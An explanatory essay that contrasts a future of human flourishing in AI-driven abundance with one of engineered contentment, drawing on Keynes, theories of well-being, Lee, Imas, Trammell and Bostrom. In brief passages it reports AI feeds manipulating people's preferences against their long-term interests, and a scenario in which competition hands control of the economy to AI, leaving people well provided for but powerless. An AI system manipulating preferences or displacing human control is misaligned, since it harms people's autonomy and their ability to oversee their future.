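# Utopian and dystopian end states of advanced AI: human flourishing in abundance and engineered contentment

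## Abundance, flourishing and contentment: what is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do most of the work that people are now paid to do, so cheaply that ordinary goods cost almost nothing. Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about what human life would then be like. Some expect people to spend their time on one another and on pursuits they choose, such as raising children, looking after the old, sport, study or worship. Others expect, or fear, that drugs, training, entertainment or attentive machines will keep people content, with little say over their own affairs and perhaps no wish for any. The two futures could be equally rich, and measures of income, housing and health might not distinguish them. People in the second might even report being happier.

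Human flourishing in abundance and engineered contentment are both end states, meaning lasting conditions of society after the transition to advanced AI. The job losses, accidents and conflicts between countries during the transition could prevent either from arriving. Anyone comparing the two assumes that the transition went tolerably well and asks what would be worth having afterwards.

Much of the vocabulary for the bad outcomes comes from two English novels. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a World State grows people in bottles, conditions them from infancy to like the rank and work it has chosen for them, and hands out a drug called soma for whatever distress remains. Hardly anyone there is poor or objects to the system. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party of Oceania spies on its members, tortures dissenters and deliberately keeps most of the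 population poor, because it wants power for its own sake. Oceania is neither rich nor content, so it is the relevant comparison for anyone who doubts that the owners of productive machines would share the output.

### Keynes and the problem of leisure

The economist John Maynard Keynes set out the hopeful version of the problem, and his misgivings about it, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during a slump, he argued that it hid a longer trend. He predicted that if capital grew by about 2 per cent a year and technical efficiency by more than 1 per cent, the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. The forecast was less bold than it sounds, since a fourfold rise over a century takes growth of only 1.4 per cent a year and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent.

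Keynes then divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above others. Relative needs may have no limit, since the standard rises with everyone's income. Absolute needs do have a limit, and he thought that people might soon reach it and prefer to spend their energies on non-economic ends. Humanity would then face what he called its permanent problem, how to use its freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

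Keynes dreaded the end of the struggle for subsistence. Evolution had fitted human instincts to that struggle, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown once it was over. His evidence was thin and came mostly from the idle rich of his own day, whom he saw as an advance guard for everyone else and who, he thought, had mostly failed to use their leisure well. He also quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever, in a heaven where others would do the singing. He replied that life would be tolerable only for those who took part in the singing, and he doubted that many could.

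The essay's best-known detail, the fifteen-hour week, comes from this worry. Keynes suggested three-hour shifts because he thought most people would have to do some work to be contented, and he wanted to spread the remaining work as widely as possible. He did not calculate the figure from the labour that production would need.

Keynes's forecast of income has held up best. He made it conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. Output per person in Britain and the United States is already several times its 1930 level, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in world population. Verdicts on his forecast of working hours differ. The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, gives him partial credit because average weekly hours in the rich world have fallen from more than 60 in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40 today. The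 economist Kaushik Basu, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* (2024), judges the prediction to have been far off the mark. Basu's view is more convincing, because The Economist's comparison includes reductions that workers had won before Keynes wrote, and forty hours is still well over twice the fifteen he predicted.

Part of the explanation is who received the gains. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012), working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off received most of the productivity gains that followed. Anyone who predicts that abundant output will lead directly to abundant free time has to explain why the same thing would not happen again. No country has yet tested whether the dread is justified. People without paid work today are an imperfect guide, because losing a job usually means losing an income as well.

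### What makes a life go well

Whether Huxley's citizens live well depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Philosophers commonly sort the answers into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life good. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

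Suppose that Marta, a retired bus driver, spends most afternoons with a neighbour who laughs at her jokes and remembers her children's birthdays. She treasures the friendship, but the neighbour feels nothing for her. Marta's son pays him to come, and she will never find out. A hedonist has to say that Marta loses nothing, since each afternoon feels exactly as it would with a real friend. A desire theorist thinks she does lose something, because she wants a friend who cares about her, and falsely believing she has one does not fulfil that desire. An objective-list theorist also thinks her life is worse than it seems to her, but because friendship is one of the things worth having and hers is a sham.

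In a second version of the story, Marta learns about the money, and a course of treatment removes her wish for anything more than pleasant company. The afternoons go on as before. The hedonist still sees no loss. A desire theorist who counts whatever desires a person happens to have now sees none either, because Marta no longer has the unfulfilled desire. Of the three, only the objective-list theorist still objects.

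Many desire theorists find this uncomfortable and amend the theory. Some count only the desires a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly. Others give less weight to adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available, because satisfying them is weak evidence of a good life. Both amendments need an account of which changes in desire are legitimate, since education and friendship also change what people want, and people generally don't think worse of a taste for music because a teacher instilled it.

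Marta's treatment is a small case of engineered contentment, which is satisfaction that someone produces by acting on people's minds or desires without improving what they have reason to care about. It is a hard case for hedonists and the simpler desire theorists because it raises the quantity by which they judge a life. Objective-list theorists avoid this problem, but they must explain how something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. They must also say who draws up the list, which becomes a pressing question if the same people run the institutions.

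People also use the word "happiness" for several things that researchers measure separately. Mood is how someone feels over minutes or days. Life satisfaction is how a person judges their life as a whole, which surveys often record as a number from 0 to 10. Flourishing is a life that goes well as a whole, and on most accounts it takes more than feeling good. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted and low for weeks and still rate life at 9. Someone who gave up hoping for much may answer 8, for much the same reason that Marta stopped minding about her neighbour. Drugs can lift mood, and lowered expectations can raise reported satisfaction, so high scores on either are weaker evidence of flourishing in a society that deliberately shapes how its members think and feel than in one that doesn't.

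### What stays scarce in a post-scarcity society

In a post-scarcity world, ordinary material goods cost almost nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in his book *Deep Utopia* for a world where, in The Economist's summary, AI can do all economically valuable work at close to zero cost. The magazine considers the label slightly misleading, with some justification, because several things would still be scarce.

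Land is the clearest case. Settling other planets would add to the supply, but it would still be finite, and a society that stayed on Earth might spend much of its new wealth on more expensive housing, as rich countries already do. Another case is positional goods, which people value because having them raises their standing over others. They meet what Keynes called relative needs. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that as societies get richer, a growing share of what people want is positional, so they spend more time competing for these goods and prices rise. If two hundred families want one of ten houses on a lake and every family's income doubles, a hundred and ninety will still go without, and only the price is likely to change. This would help explain why people did not cut their work to fifteen hours a week as they grew richer.

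Some of this competition is wasteful. Bostrom observes that if everyone agreed to stop, they would all have more time for better things. Other contests are worth having for their own sake, even when machines play better. Interest in chess, for example, has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Human attention stays scarce too. Even if a machine could hold a million conversations at once, a father would have only so many evenings to spend with his daughter. Authority also stays scarce, because two groups that disagree about how to run a city or an army cannot both have the final say, however cheap goods become. Post-scarcity would therefore leave open who makes decisions, and whether people's comfort depends on rights they can enforce or on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

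### What the heads of AI companies promise

The people who run the leading AI laboratories have made large promises and forecasts about abundance, and they have a commercial interest in being believed. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could in theory have anything else. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, and trusted people to find new things to do and to want. His essay includes both flourishing and engineered contentment. He wrote that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, though some will probably decide to "plug in". He also called social media feeds an example of misaligned AI that already exists, because they serve people's short-term preferences by overriding their long-term ones.

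By late 2026 Altman's emphasis had moved from output to control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), he and his colleague Greg Brockman named "human empowerment" as what AI should maximise. They treated it as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Earlier that month, as Tahiti Infos reported in *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l'IA* (2026), Altman had said it was a terrible sales pitch to promise people a cure for cancer in exchange for living like a Labrador, pampered by machines and with no control over their future. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which OpenAI published as his personal view, described how such a life might come about without anyone choosing it. If human involvement only slows a company down, competition pushes its owners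 to hand control to AI, and across a whole economy people could end up well provided for and irrelevant.

Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, has made similar promises with more warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment", but argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worried about an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. He also judged that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency matters more in the end than their need for income, and that policy can give people time to work out an answer but cannot supply one. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the essay that made him known as an optimist, he admitted that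 his picture consisted of guesses and that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI. One of the guesses, as summarized by Financial Express in *‘AI could make humans live up to 150 years’*, is that new drugs or targeted light and magnetic fields might relieve everyday low mood and irritability. Such a treatment could be ordinary medicine for someone who chooses it, but it would be close to soma if it were given to people so that they stop minding how they live.

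Forecasts of when AI could deliver any of this vary widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who surveys AI news weekly, wrote in *AI #195* (November 2026) that systems able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further off. By this he means systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) collects older and broader estimates. In a large 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every cognitive and physical task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the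 median date for a first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. This shift shows rising expectations, but its size is also a reason not to rely heavily on the current figure.

The economic forecasts differ even more. O'Neill and colleagues compare studies in which AI adds a few per cent to world output over a decade, studies in which growth becomes explosive, and one in which humanity dies out. They attribute much of the gap to different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. AI researchers mostly expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task, but most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only what models of roughly GPT-4's generation, released in 2023, could do. The low estimates are therefore a poor guide to the effects of more capable systems, but this does not confirm the high ones, which assume that AI will improve itself and replace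 human labour throughout the economy.

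## The hope that people turn to care and relationships

If machines took over most production, people would still have something to offer one another. A patient may want a person beside her when she gets her scan results, even if software read the scan. Some writers conclude that human work will move from making things to nursing, teaching, hosting and keeping company, but they disagree about why. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist, investor and former head of Google China, argued in 2018 that machines cannot love. The economist Alex Imas argues that people who already have plenty of goods will pay for human involvement even when a machine could do the job just as well.

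### Kai-Fu Lee's case for compassionate work

Lee came to his view through illness. In a talk, *How AI can save our humanity* (2018), he described sitting beside his wife during a difficult labour in December 1991 and planning to leave within the hour to present his AI research to the head of Apple. His daughter was born in time, so he did not have to choose. He kept putting work first until September 2013, when he learned he had stage IV lymphoma. Lee wrote in *A blueprint for coexistence with Artificial Intelligence* that one of his strongest feelings was regret at having given so little time to the people he loved. The cancer went into remission. He moved closer to his mother and took weeks off instead of days when his grown children came home.

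He concluded from this that, in the economy, routine jobs were never the reason people exist, so people could be glad to lose them as long as society created other work. He placed jobs on a grid by how much creativity and how much compassion they need, and gave AI a different role in each corner.

| | Little compassion needed | Much compassion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | AI takes over the job, as in telesales | AI does the analysis and a person supplies the warmth |
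| Creative or strategic work | AI is a tool for scientists, artists and writers | People do the job, using both abilities |

An earlier version of the grid had only the creative scale, but Lee pointed out in his slides for *The Era of AI* (2020) that a wave of unemployed people could hardly all become creative. The second scale added jobs that many more people could do, such as teacher, social worker, tour guide and companion for older people.

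Medicine was one of Lee's favourite examples. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he imagined a clinic where AI makes the diagnosis and the doctor rarely overrules it. The doctor would deliver the news kindly, listen to the patient's story and answer questions, which takes far longer than the five minutes patients get in many countries. People might learn to do this in four years instead of ten, so he expected many more carers and cheaper health care. On this account, automation adds caring jobs because the money a health service saves on diagnosis can pay for much more of its other work.

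Lee did not trust the market to put things right by itself. In *AI Superpowers*, quoted in Strategic Finance's *A new AI social contract*, he proposed a "social investment stipend", a decent government salary for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. He offered it as an alternative to a universal basic income, which pays every citizen a regular sum with no conditions. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, Lee accused optimists in the technology industry of assuming that displaced workers would use the money to reinvent themselves, as a successful entrepreneur might. He thought most would move to another job that was about to disappear. He still wanted to guarantee everyone food, shelter and basic health care.

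Making the stipend conditional on care shows carers that society values what they do, but it also means that officials must decide what counts as care and check that people are doing it. A man who moves in with his sick mother would presumably qualify. It is less clear that he should lose the money if she mostly wants to be left alone, or that a neighbour who spends her days praying for the parish should never get it. With an unconditional income, recipients make these choices themselves. The labour organiser Ai-jen Poo describes a more modest plan in The Fuller Project's *Ai-jen Poo's big idea*. Everyone would contribute to a single social insurance fund that would help families pay for child care, family leave and long-term care, without the need to pay carers a salary.

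Lee's account of what machines cannot do is now mostly out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood*, Lee (2019) wrote that AI cannot invent as scientists, novelists and artists can, and that nobody would want a chatbot to tell them they had cancer. Since then, many people have turned to chatbots for comfort as well as information. In a pretest that Columbia Business School describes, participants generally could not tell AI-generated pictures from lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, even when they felt sure they could. Lee's claim that robots lack the delicate touch needed to look after an infant or an old person has held up better. He made it in a 2018 essay excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Artificial intelligence will result in loss of jobs* (2018), and eight years later he pointed out that robots still lag well behind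 AI models.

By then he had changed the basis of his advice. According to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), Lee now concedes every data-rich field to AI, though he still denies that it has an intuitive, creative side. His most important suggestion is to move towards human relationships, because he predicts that people will entrust their children or their safety only to another person. This depends on what people will accept, so it could be true even if machines could do everything. It needs evidence about people's preferences, which is where Imas's argument starts.

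### Why richer people might buy more human attention

Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and works for the AI company Google DeepMind. His essay *What will be scarce?* (2026) begins with structural change, the movement of workers and spending between sectors when technology makes one of them far more productive. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are today. Food became cheap and people could only eat so much, so they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. Farming became a smaller part of the economy even though it produced more than ever.

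Economists explain such shifts with two effects. The price effect comes from Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere or they will find other jobs, so haircuts become more expensive relative to machine-made goods. If people keep getting haircuts about as often, haircuts take up a larger share of spending.

The income effect depends on what people want more of as they get richer. Economists measure this by income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a family's income rises by 10 per cent, and the family spends 3 per cent more on groceries and 15 per cent more in restaurants. The elasticity is 0.3 for groceries and 1.5 for restaurants. Anything with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of the budget as income rises.

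Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes more than 75 per cent of the observed structural change to income effects and the rest to prices. If rising incomes are the main cause, spending could keep moving towards human services even after machines can perform them, so long as richer people prefer a person. A shift driven mainly by prices would continue only until machines could perform those services.

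The estimate doesn't show that they do, because it covers broad sectors, and "services" include insurance, broadband and streaming films, which few people buy for human contact. Imas therefore adds evidence from household budgets. In the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for categories such as eating out, entertainment and education. This evidence is more relevant, but a family that pays for a tutor today may just want the best teaching available, and would switch if a machine taught better.

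Imas expects growth in what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services whose value lies partly in human involvement. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, guides, cooks and craftspeople. He opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. In a later conversation on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, Imas gave a more exact test. A job belongs to the sector if customers would pay extra to have a person do at least one of its tasks while machines did all the others. His example was a doctor who delivers the diagnosis and offers support, much as in Lee's clinic.

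Imas accepts that workers' share of total income may fall, and argues only that it will not fall to zero. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Countries that depend on producing commodities for richer ones could lose their customers without having the incomes to support a relational sector of their own.

### What a household would do with cheap goods

Suppose a household has $100 to spend, and spends $80 on goods and $20 on human services. The price of goods then falls by 90 percent, so what it bought for $80 now costs $8. If the household buys twice as many goods as before for $16 and spends the remaining $84 on human services, their share of its budget rises from a fifth to more than four fifths.

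However, the household would not get four times as much attention. Teachers and masseurs have only so many hours, and other households would be bidding for the same ones, so part of the extra 64 would go to higher pay for the same work. Concerts and classes can spread one person's time over many people. But however much incomes grow, people cannot, on average, receive more hours of one-to-one care than they give.

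The calculation also assumes that the household still has 100 to spend. If its members used to make goods and now live by serving other households, they get back only 84 in wages, and the other 16 goes to whoever owns the machines. Patel raised this problem with Imas and Trammell, pointing out that people want human baristas but an automated factory that buys from other automated factories has no need for them. Households will have less to spend in the next round unless the owners also spend their 16 on human services or a government taxes it and gives it back.

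Now suppose the owners receive all the income and spend a fifth of it on human services. Everyone else earns 20 between them instead of 84. They might still have enough goods, since 20 would buy goods that used to cost 200. But their work and social standing would depend on what a few rich people happened to want from them, and they might be unable to afford land or housing.

Imas raised a version of this worry in earlier work, where he described how automation could shrink an economy if the people with money already had all they wanted and the people who wanted things had no money. He answers that the wish for status and exclusive things is hard to satisfy, so the rich keep spending. He observes that billionaires buy handmade clothes, art by named artists and food that other people have picked and cooked. This is a reason to think the figure would be above zero, but not a reason to raise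 it from 20 to 84. Owners who preferred to build more machines could spend far less than a fifth.

The hope therefore depends on broad ownership or redistribution as well as on people wanting human company. Lee made this clearer than Imas's essay does, writing in *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch* that governments would have to raise and redistribute an "astronomical amount of money". The people who controlled the machines might not let them.

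### Singers, yurts and new machines

Trammell doubts that even a rich and equal society would spend most of its money on services provided by people. On Patel's podcast, he imagined a Mongolian in the distant past trying to forecast the effects of automation. This person knew of horses, yogurt, yurts and singers, and no machine could replace the singers. He might have predicted that people would soon have all the transport, yogurt and housing they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers has stayed negligible.

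He made the point more sharply in a reply under Imas's essay. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers and craftwork since the Dark Ages, and societies are now hundreds of times richer. If getting richer were enough, singers should have done very well by now. He thinks it is a mistake to compare rich and poor households at one moment, when both choose from the same goods and services, and expect the whole society to spend like the rich household once it is that rich. A medieval lord's budget would be a poor guide to what an American on 40,000 dollars spends on human service today, because growth has changed what there is to buy.

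The household with 100 to spend had 84 left for human services because it wanted only twice as many goods as before. If new inventions lead it to buy five times as many, it has 60 left. If it buys ten times as many, it spends 80 on goods and 20 on human services, the same split it started with.

Imas replies that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. Education, care, hospitality and similar local services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, so the relational sector is already large. But that figure includes both jobs where customers want a person and jobs where they have no alternative. Most care homes employ people because no robot can yet lift, wash and feed a frail resident safely.

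He also argues that craftwork declined in the industrial age because most families were still poor enough to need the cheaper shirts, and that demand for it could return once those shirts cost almost nothing. Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, adds the history of photography. Cheap photographs put many portrait painters out of work in the nineteenth century, yet painters went on to develop Impressionism and Cubism, and more people now make a living as artists than ever before. This is encouraging about art but weaker evidence about jobs, since the population has also grown and Trammell's dispute is about the share of spending.

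Computing supports both of them. According to Patel, the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, so machine output can multiply without coming to dominate people's spending. Yet an H100, the Nvidia chip on which companies run AI models, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though newer and better chips exist, because more capable models have made computing power more valuable. If inventions of this kind continue, people may always find new machine-made things to want.

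Trammell has the better argument about the long run, because Imas's evidence mostly leaves out goods that do not exist yet. But the past cannot settle the matter, because every new product so far has employed people somewhere along its supply chain. Trammell notes that even for computers and electronics in the United States, about half the value goes to labour once suppliers are counted. People who lost one job could therefore find another making the new products, and did not have to rely on demand for human performers such as singers. Production with no people anywhere in the chain would be new, and Trammell himself says the outcome could go either way.

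Neither economist has the evidence to settle their disagreement. Imas told Patel that researchers would have to offer people a fully automated service, then the same service with a person doing one of the tasks, and find out how much more they would pay for the second. He knows of no such data for the range of jobs that matter.

### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas has tested part of his theory in experiments. He borrows the critic René Girard's idea of mimetic desire, which is that people want things because others want them, and want them even more when others cannot have them. Like Keynes's relative needs, such desires may have no limit. If human-made things satisfy this kind of desire better than machine-made ones, demand for human-made things should keep growing with income.

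Imas and Kristof Madarasz offered people a product and told some of them that a randomly chosen group would have no chance to get it. Those who were told this were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the exclusion was no sign of quality because it was random.

He and Graelin Mandel then tested whether using AI weakens the effect. Participants bid for physical art prints that the researchers described as made with or without AI, and as either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Each percentage compares an only copy with a print of the same kind from a large edition, so if both kinds were worth 100 in a large edition, the only copies would be worth 144 and 121.

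Imas said on Patel's podcast that participants paid real money, each saw only one version, and the large edition had 500 copies. When there was a single copy, people valued the human-made print much more highly than the AI-generated one. He also said that the number of copies made no difference to how much people valued the AI print. That does not fit the 21 per cent gain in his essay, unless the gain was too uncertain to count as a difference. The essay gives no sample size, so the two figures are best read as showing only the direction of the effect.

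Other studies also find that people say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which labelling a painting "AI-made" lowered people's ratings of its beauty, profundity and worth. In one case, this happened even though participants said they could not tell the works apart. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

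People who say they value human writing more may not pay more for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated, stopped them partway through, and asked how much of their payment for taking part they would give up to read the rest. Readers who thought that AI had written the story found it less authentic and evocative, and 40 per cent of participants said they would pay less for such a story (Bowdoin College, *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, 2025). Yet readers who were told that AI wrote the story offered as much to finish it as those who were told that a person did.

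The results for stories and art prints may differ because people were buying different things. A reader who wants to know how a story ends gets the same satisfaction whoever wrote it, but a print is something to own, and perhaps a way to feel connected with its maker. If so, human authorship will protect painters better than it protects thriller writers. Most of the hope depends on nurses, teachers and carers, but none of these experiments offered a choice between a human nurse and a machine.

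Exclusivity also raises a difficulty that Aldous Huxley described in his essay "The Boundaries of Utopia" (1931), a year before *Brave New World*. He argued that some experiences are precious only while few people have them. Opening an empty beach to everyone, for example, destroys the emptiness people came for. To the extent that people value human-made things because others must go without them, abundance cannot spread the benefit, just as it cannot with the houses on the lake.

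This objection mostly doesn't apply to care. A boy who learns to read with a patient teacher gains no less because the girl next door has a patient teacher too. But Imas relies on the desire for exclusive things to explain why demand would keep growing, and it is much less plausible that people would want ever more nursing. Spending on exclusive goods could provide secure jobs for a long time, but it would do less good than care, adding little to human flourishing because one buyer's gain in standing is another's loss.

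That point is a long way off. Lee cited a World Health Organization forecast that the world would be short of about 18 million health workers by 2030, and many old people today would welcome any regular visitor. Care could therefore provide a great deal of work for decades, even without people's wish to outdo their neighbours, if somebody paid for it. Those who need care most seldom have money to spare, which is another reason the hope depends on redistribution.

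### Whether paid warmth is the same good as love

Lee's own story fits awkwardly with his remedy. When he fell ill, he regretted the time he had not given to his mother, wife and children, and he could not have made up for it by hiring someone. Yet one of the new jobs he suggests in *A blueprint for coexistence* is a companion who takes ageing parents to the doctor when their children cannot. The companion might be very good company, but would not give the parents time with their children.

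People who are paid to care can still feel real warmth. A nursery worker is paid for her time and skill and may also become fond of the children, whereas Marta's neighbour, in the earlier example, was paid to fake a friendship. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023) argues that looking after a child, or a husband with Alzheimer's disease, is unlike a negotiated contract, because one person depends on the other, and the carer has to take responsibility for them while protecting what independence they have. Good nurses do this every day, and most patients would rather have a skilled nurse than a loving but unskilled son.

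Wages cannot secure attachment to a particular person. A paid carer can hand over to a colleague at the end of her shift and later leave for a better job, and nobody should blame her. A daughter who did the same would have misunderstood what her father wanted from her. As in Marta's case, an objective-list theorist, unlike a hedonist, would count the missing attachment as a loss even if the father felt just as well looked after.

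Selling warmth can also make it less sincere. The head of Starbucks credited handwritten notes on cups with helping to bring customers back to sit in its cafés. A note is a small kindness when a barista chooses to write it, but less so if she writes it because the company counts them, and customers may learn to tell the difference. Imas acknowledges that people in his relational sector might still be employees selling their labour to the owners of capital. Those owners would have a reason to standardise friendliness.

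Cheap goods could help relationships more directly, by giving people time for them. The household that spent 80 on goods and 20 on services could keep its old standard of living for 28, so if its wages held up, it could give up almost three quarters of its paid work. A father might spend the extra days with his daughter. But people have taken much less of their growing wealth as free time than Keynes expected, so this would not happen by itself.

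Unpaid care would also not show up in economic figures. Garlow and Slaughter (2025) borrow an example from the economist Tim Jackson, in which new parents sit in a circle feeding and soothing their babies. This would count as economic value only if each parent passed their baby to the next and charged for looking after another. Imas's relational sector also leaves out unpaid care, because it includes only what people buy. A woman who looks after her own father adds nothing to that sector, though she could be paid through Lee's stipend.

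## The solved world: meaning when human effort is no longer needed

A woman looks after her frail father because he needs help and might not get it otherwise. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what reason she would have left if a machine could wash him, feed him and cheer him up better than she can. He supposes that people have built superintelligence safely, used it well and reached what he calls a post-instrumental condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. His book is the fullest account of a good outcome that goes beyond the end of jobs.

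Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* takes the form of lectures that an older Bostrom gives over a week, with students interrupting, and it tries out ideas more often than it defends them. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview, he said he was not trying to sell utopia. He set aside whether people can get AI to do what they want, and whether they would use it to oppress one another, to ask what comes next. Everyone has always had things they needed to do, from finding food to brushing their teeth. Bostrom compares these necessities to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, and wonders what would happen to people if the necessities were gone.

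### From cheap goods to editable minds

Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most earlier utopias were shallow. Their inhabitants still fall ill and run short of things, but they share fairly and treat the sick for free. Bostrom goes further in four steps, which Cuthbertson sets out in *AI and the meaning of life*. In a post-scarcity world, ordinary goods are plentiful. In a post-work world, machines also do the jobs, except for a few, such as priest or politician, where people may insist on a human. In a post-instrumental world, machines do everything else better too, including the things people now do for themselves and their families. In a plastic world, technology can also reshape bodies and minds at will.

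Raising a child shows what each step takes away. Suppose Nadia has a six-year-old son. She works to pay for his food and clothes, pushes him at school so he can find a job one day, teaches him to read and sits with him when he is frightened. Once goods cost almost nothing, he has food and clothes whatever she earns, as long as the family gets its share. Once machines do the jobs, she no longer has to prepare him for one, and his school could teach conversation, sport and music for their own sake. Bostrom would welcome this, because he wants a culture that values enjoyment and appreciation above usefulness and efficiency.

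In the post-instrumental world, a machine teaches the boy to read in less time than Nadia could and never loses its temper with him. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's suggestion that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Nadia would not even need to exercise to be fit enough to run after him, because tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* lists these robots among Bostrom's examples.

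In the plastic world nobody has to teach the boy to read, because technology could write the skill straight into his brain. Bostrom does not expect this to be easy. He agreed in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that it could mean altering billions or trillions of connections between brain cells. Someone would have to map the boy's connections, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what he already knows or altering his personality too much. The same technology could remove Nadia's wish to bring up her son, or give her the satisfaction of having raised a child well without her having one.

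By this stage a machine can do everything the boy needs better than Nadia can. Her remaining reasons to care for him herself are that she enjoys his company, that he is her son, and that he may want her rather than the machine. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem. Most of the book is about "deep redundancy", the loss of every practical use for effort.

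### What Bostrom would put in its place

Bostrom starts from an empty life and adds good things one at a time, beginning with pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He says pleasure might be the most important thing in utopia, even without counting the end of pain and disease. The philosopher David Pearce has built a programme on a similar idea.

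Bostrom adds to pleasure what he calls the texture of experience, meaning what the pleasure is about. People could take delight in beauty, in understanding something true or in admiring goodness, and technology could improve this ability. They might eventually run out of profound truths simple enough for a human mind, but he points out that smaller pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated. A person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

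The person imagined so far has only had experiences, so Bostrom next adds activity that people value for its own sake. A man who loves dancing has no reason to stop just because a robot dances better. Artificial purpose gives such activity a goal. Golfers want the ball in the hole but accept a rule against carrying it there. Similarly, people in utopia could set themselves goals that rule out asking a machine for help.

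Bostrom's last addition is people's ties to one another and to traditions. A community that had robots perform its rituals would not be keeping its tradition going. Once urgent reasons for acting are gone, Bostrom expects people to notice many more reasons like these, such as the wish to honour ancestors or to arrange a day in a pleasing way. He calls these quiet values and compares them to stars, which the sun hides during the day.

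Some of these goods depend much more than others on people not altering their minds. Pleasure and rich experience would be easiest to provide in a plastic world, since technology could produce them directly. For the same reason, they do least to distinguish flourishing from engineered contentment, because a government that wanted a docile population could supply them too. It could also supply a feeling of meaning. Alexander therefore argues that the real worry is that people in utopia might wrongly feel that their lives were full of meaning, rather than that they would feel bored or empty.

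People would still have some reason to dance in a solved world. Technology could give a man the memory of an evening's dancing and the good feeling it leaves, but he would not have danced. An objective-list theorist can count that as a loss, though a hedonist cannot. People could also still set themselves artificial goals, but would be only weakly bound by them. A climber can forbid herself to use a helicopter or to switch off her fear. But if the climb becomes tedious, she can delete her wish to reach the top, and nobody can complain because she set the goal herself.

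### A promise that a machine cannot keep

Another person's wishes can still require human effort. Suppose Ruth is expecting a baby and asks her old friend Daniel to knit a blanket, and he promises to. A machine could make a softer one in seconds, but it couldn't give Ruth what she wants, because she asked for a blanket made by Daniel. If Daniel passed off a machine-made blanket as his own, Ruth might be just as pleased, but like Marta with her paid friend, she would be wrong to believe she had what she wanted.

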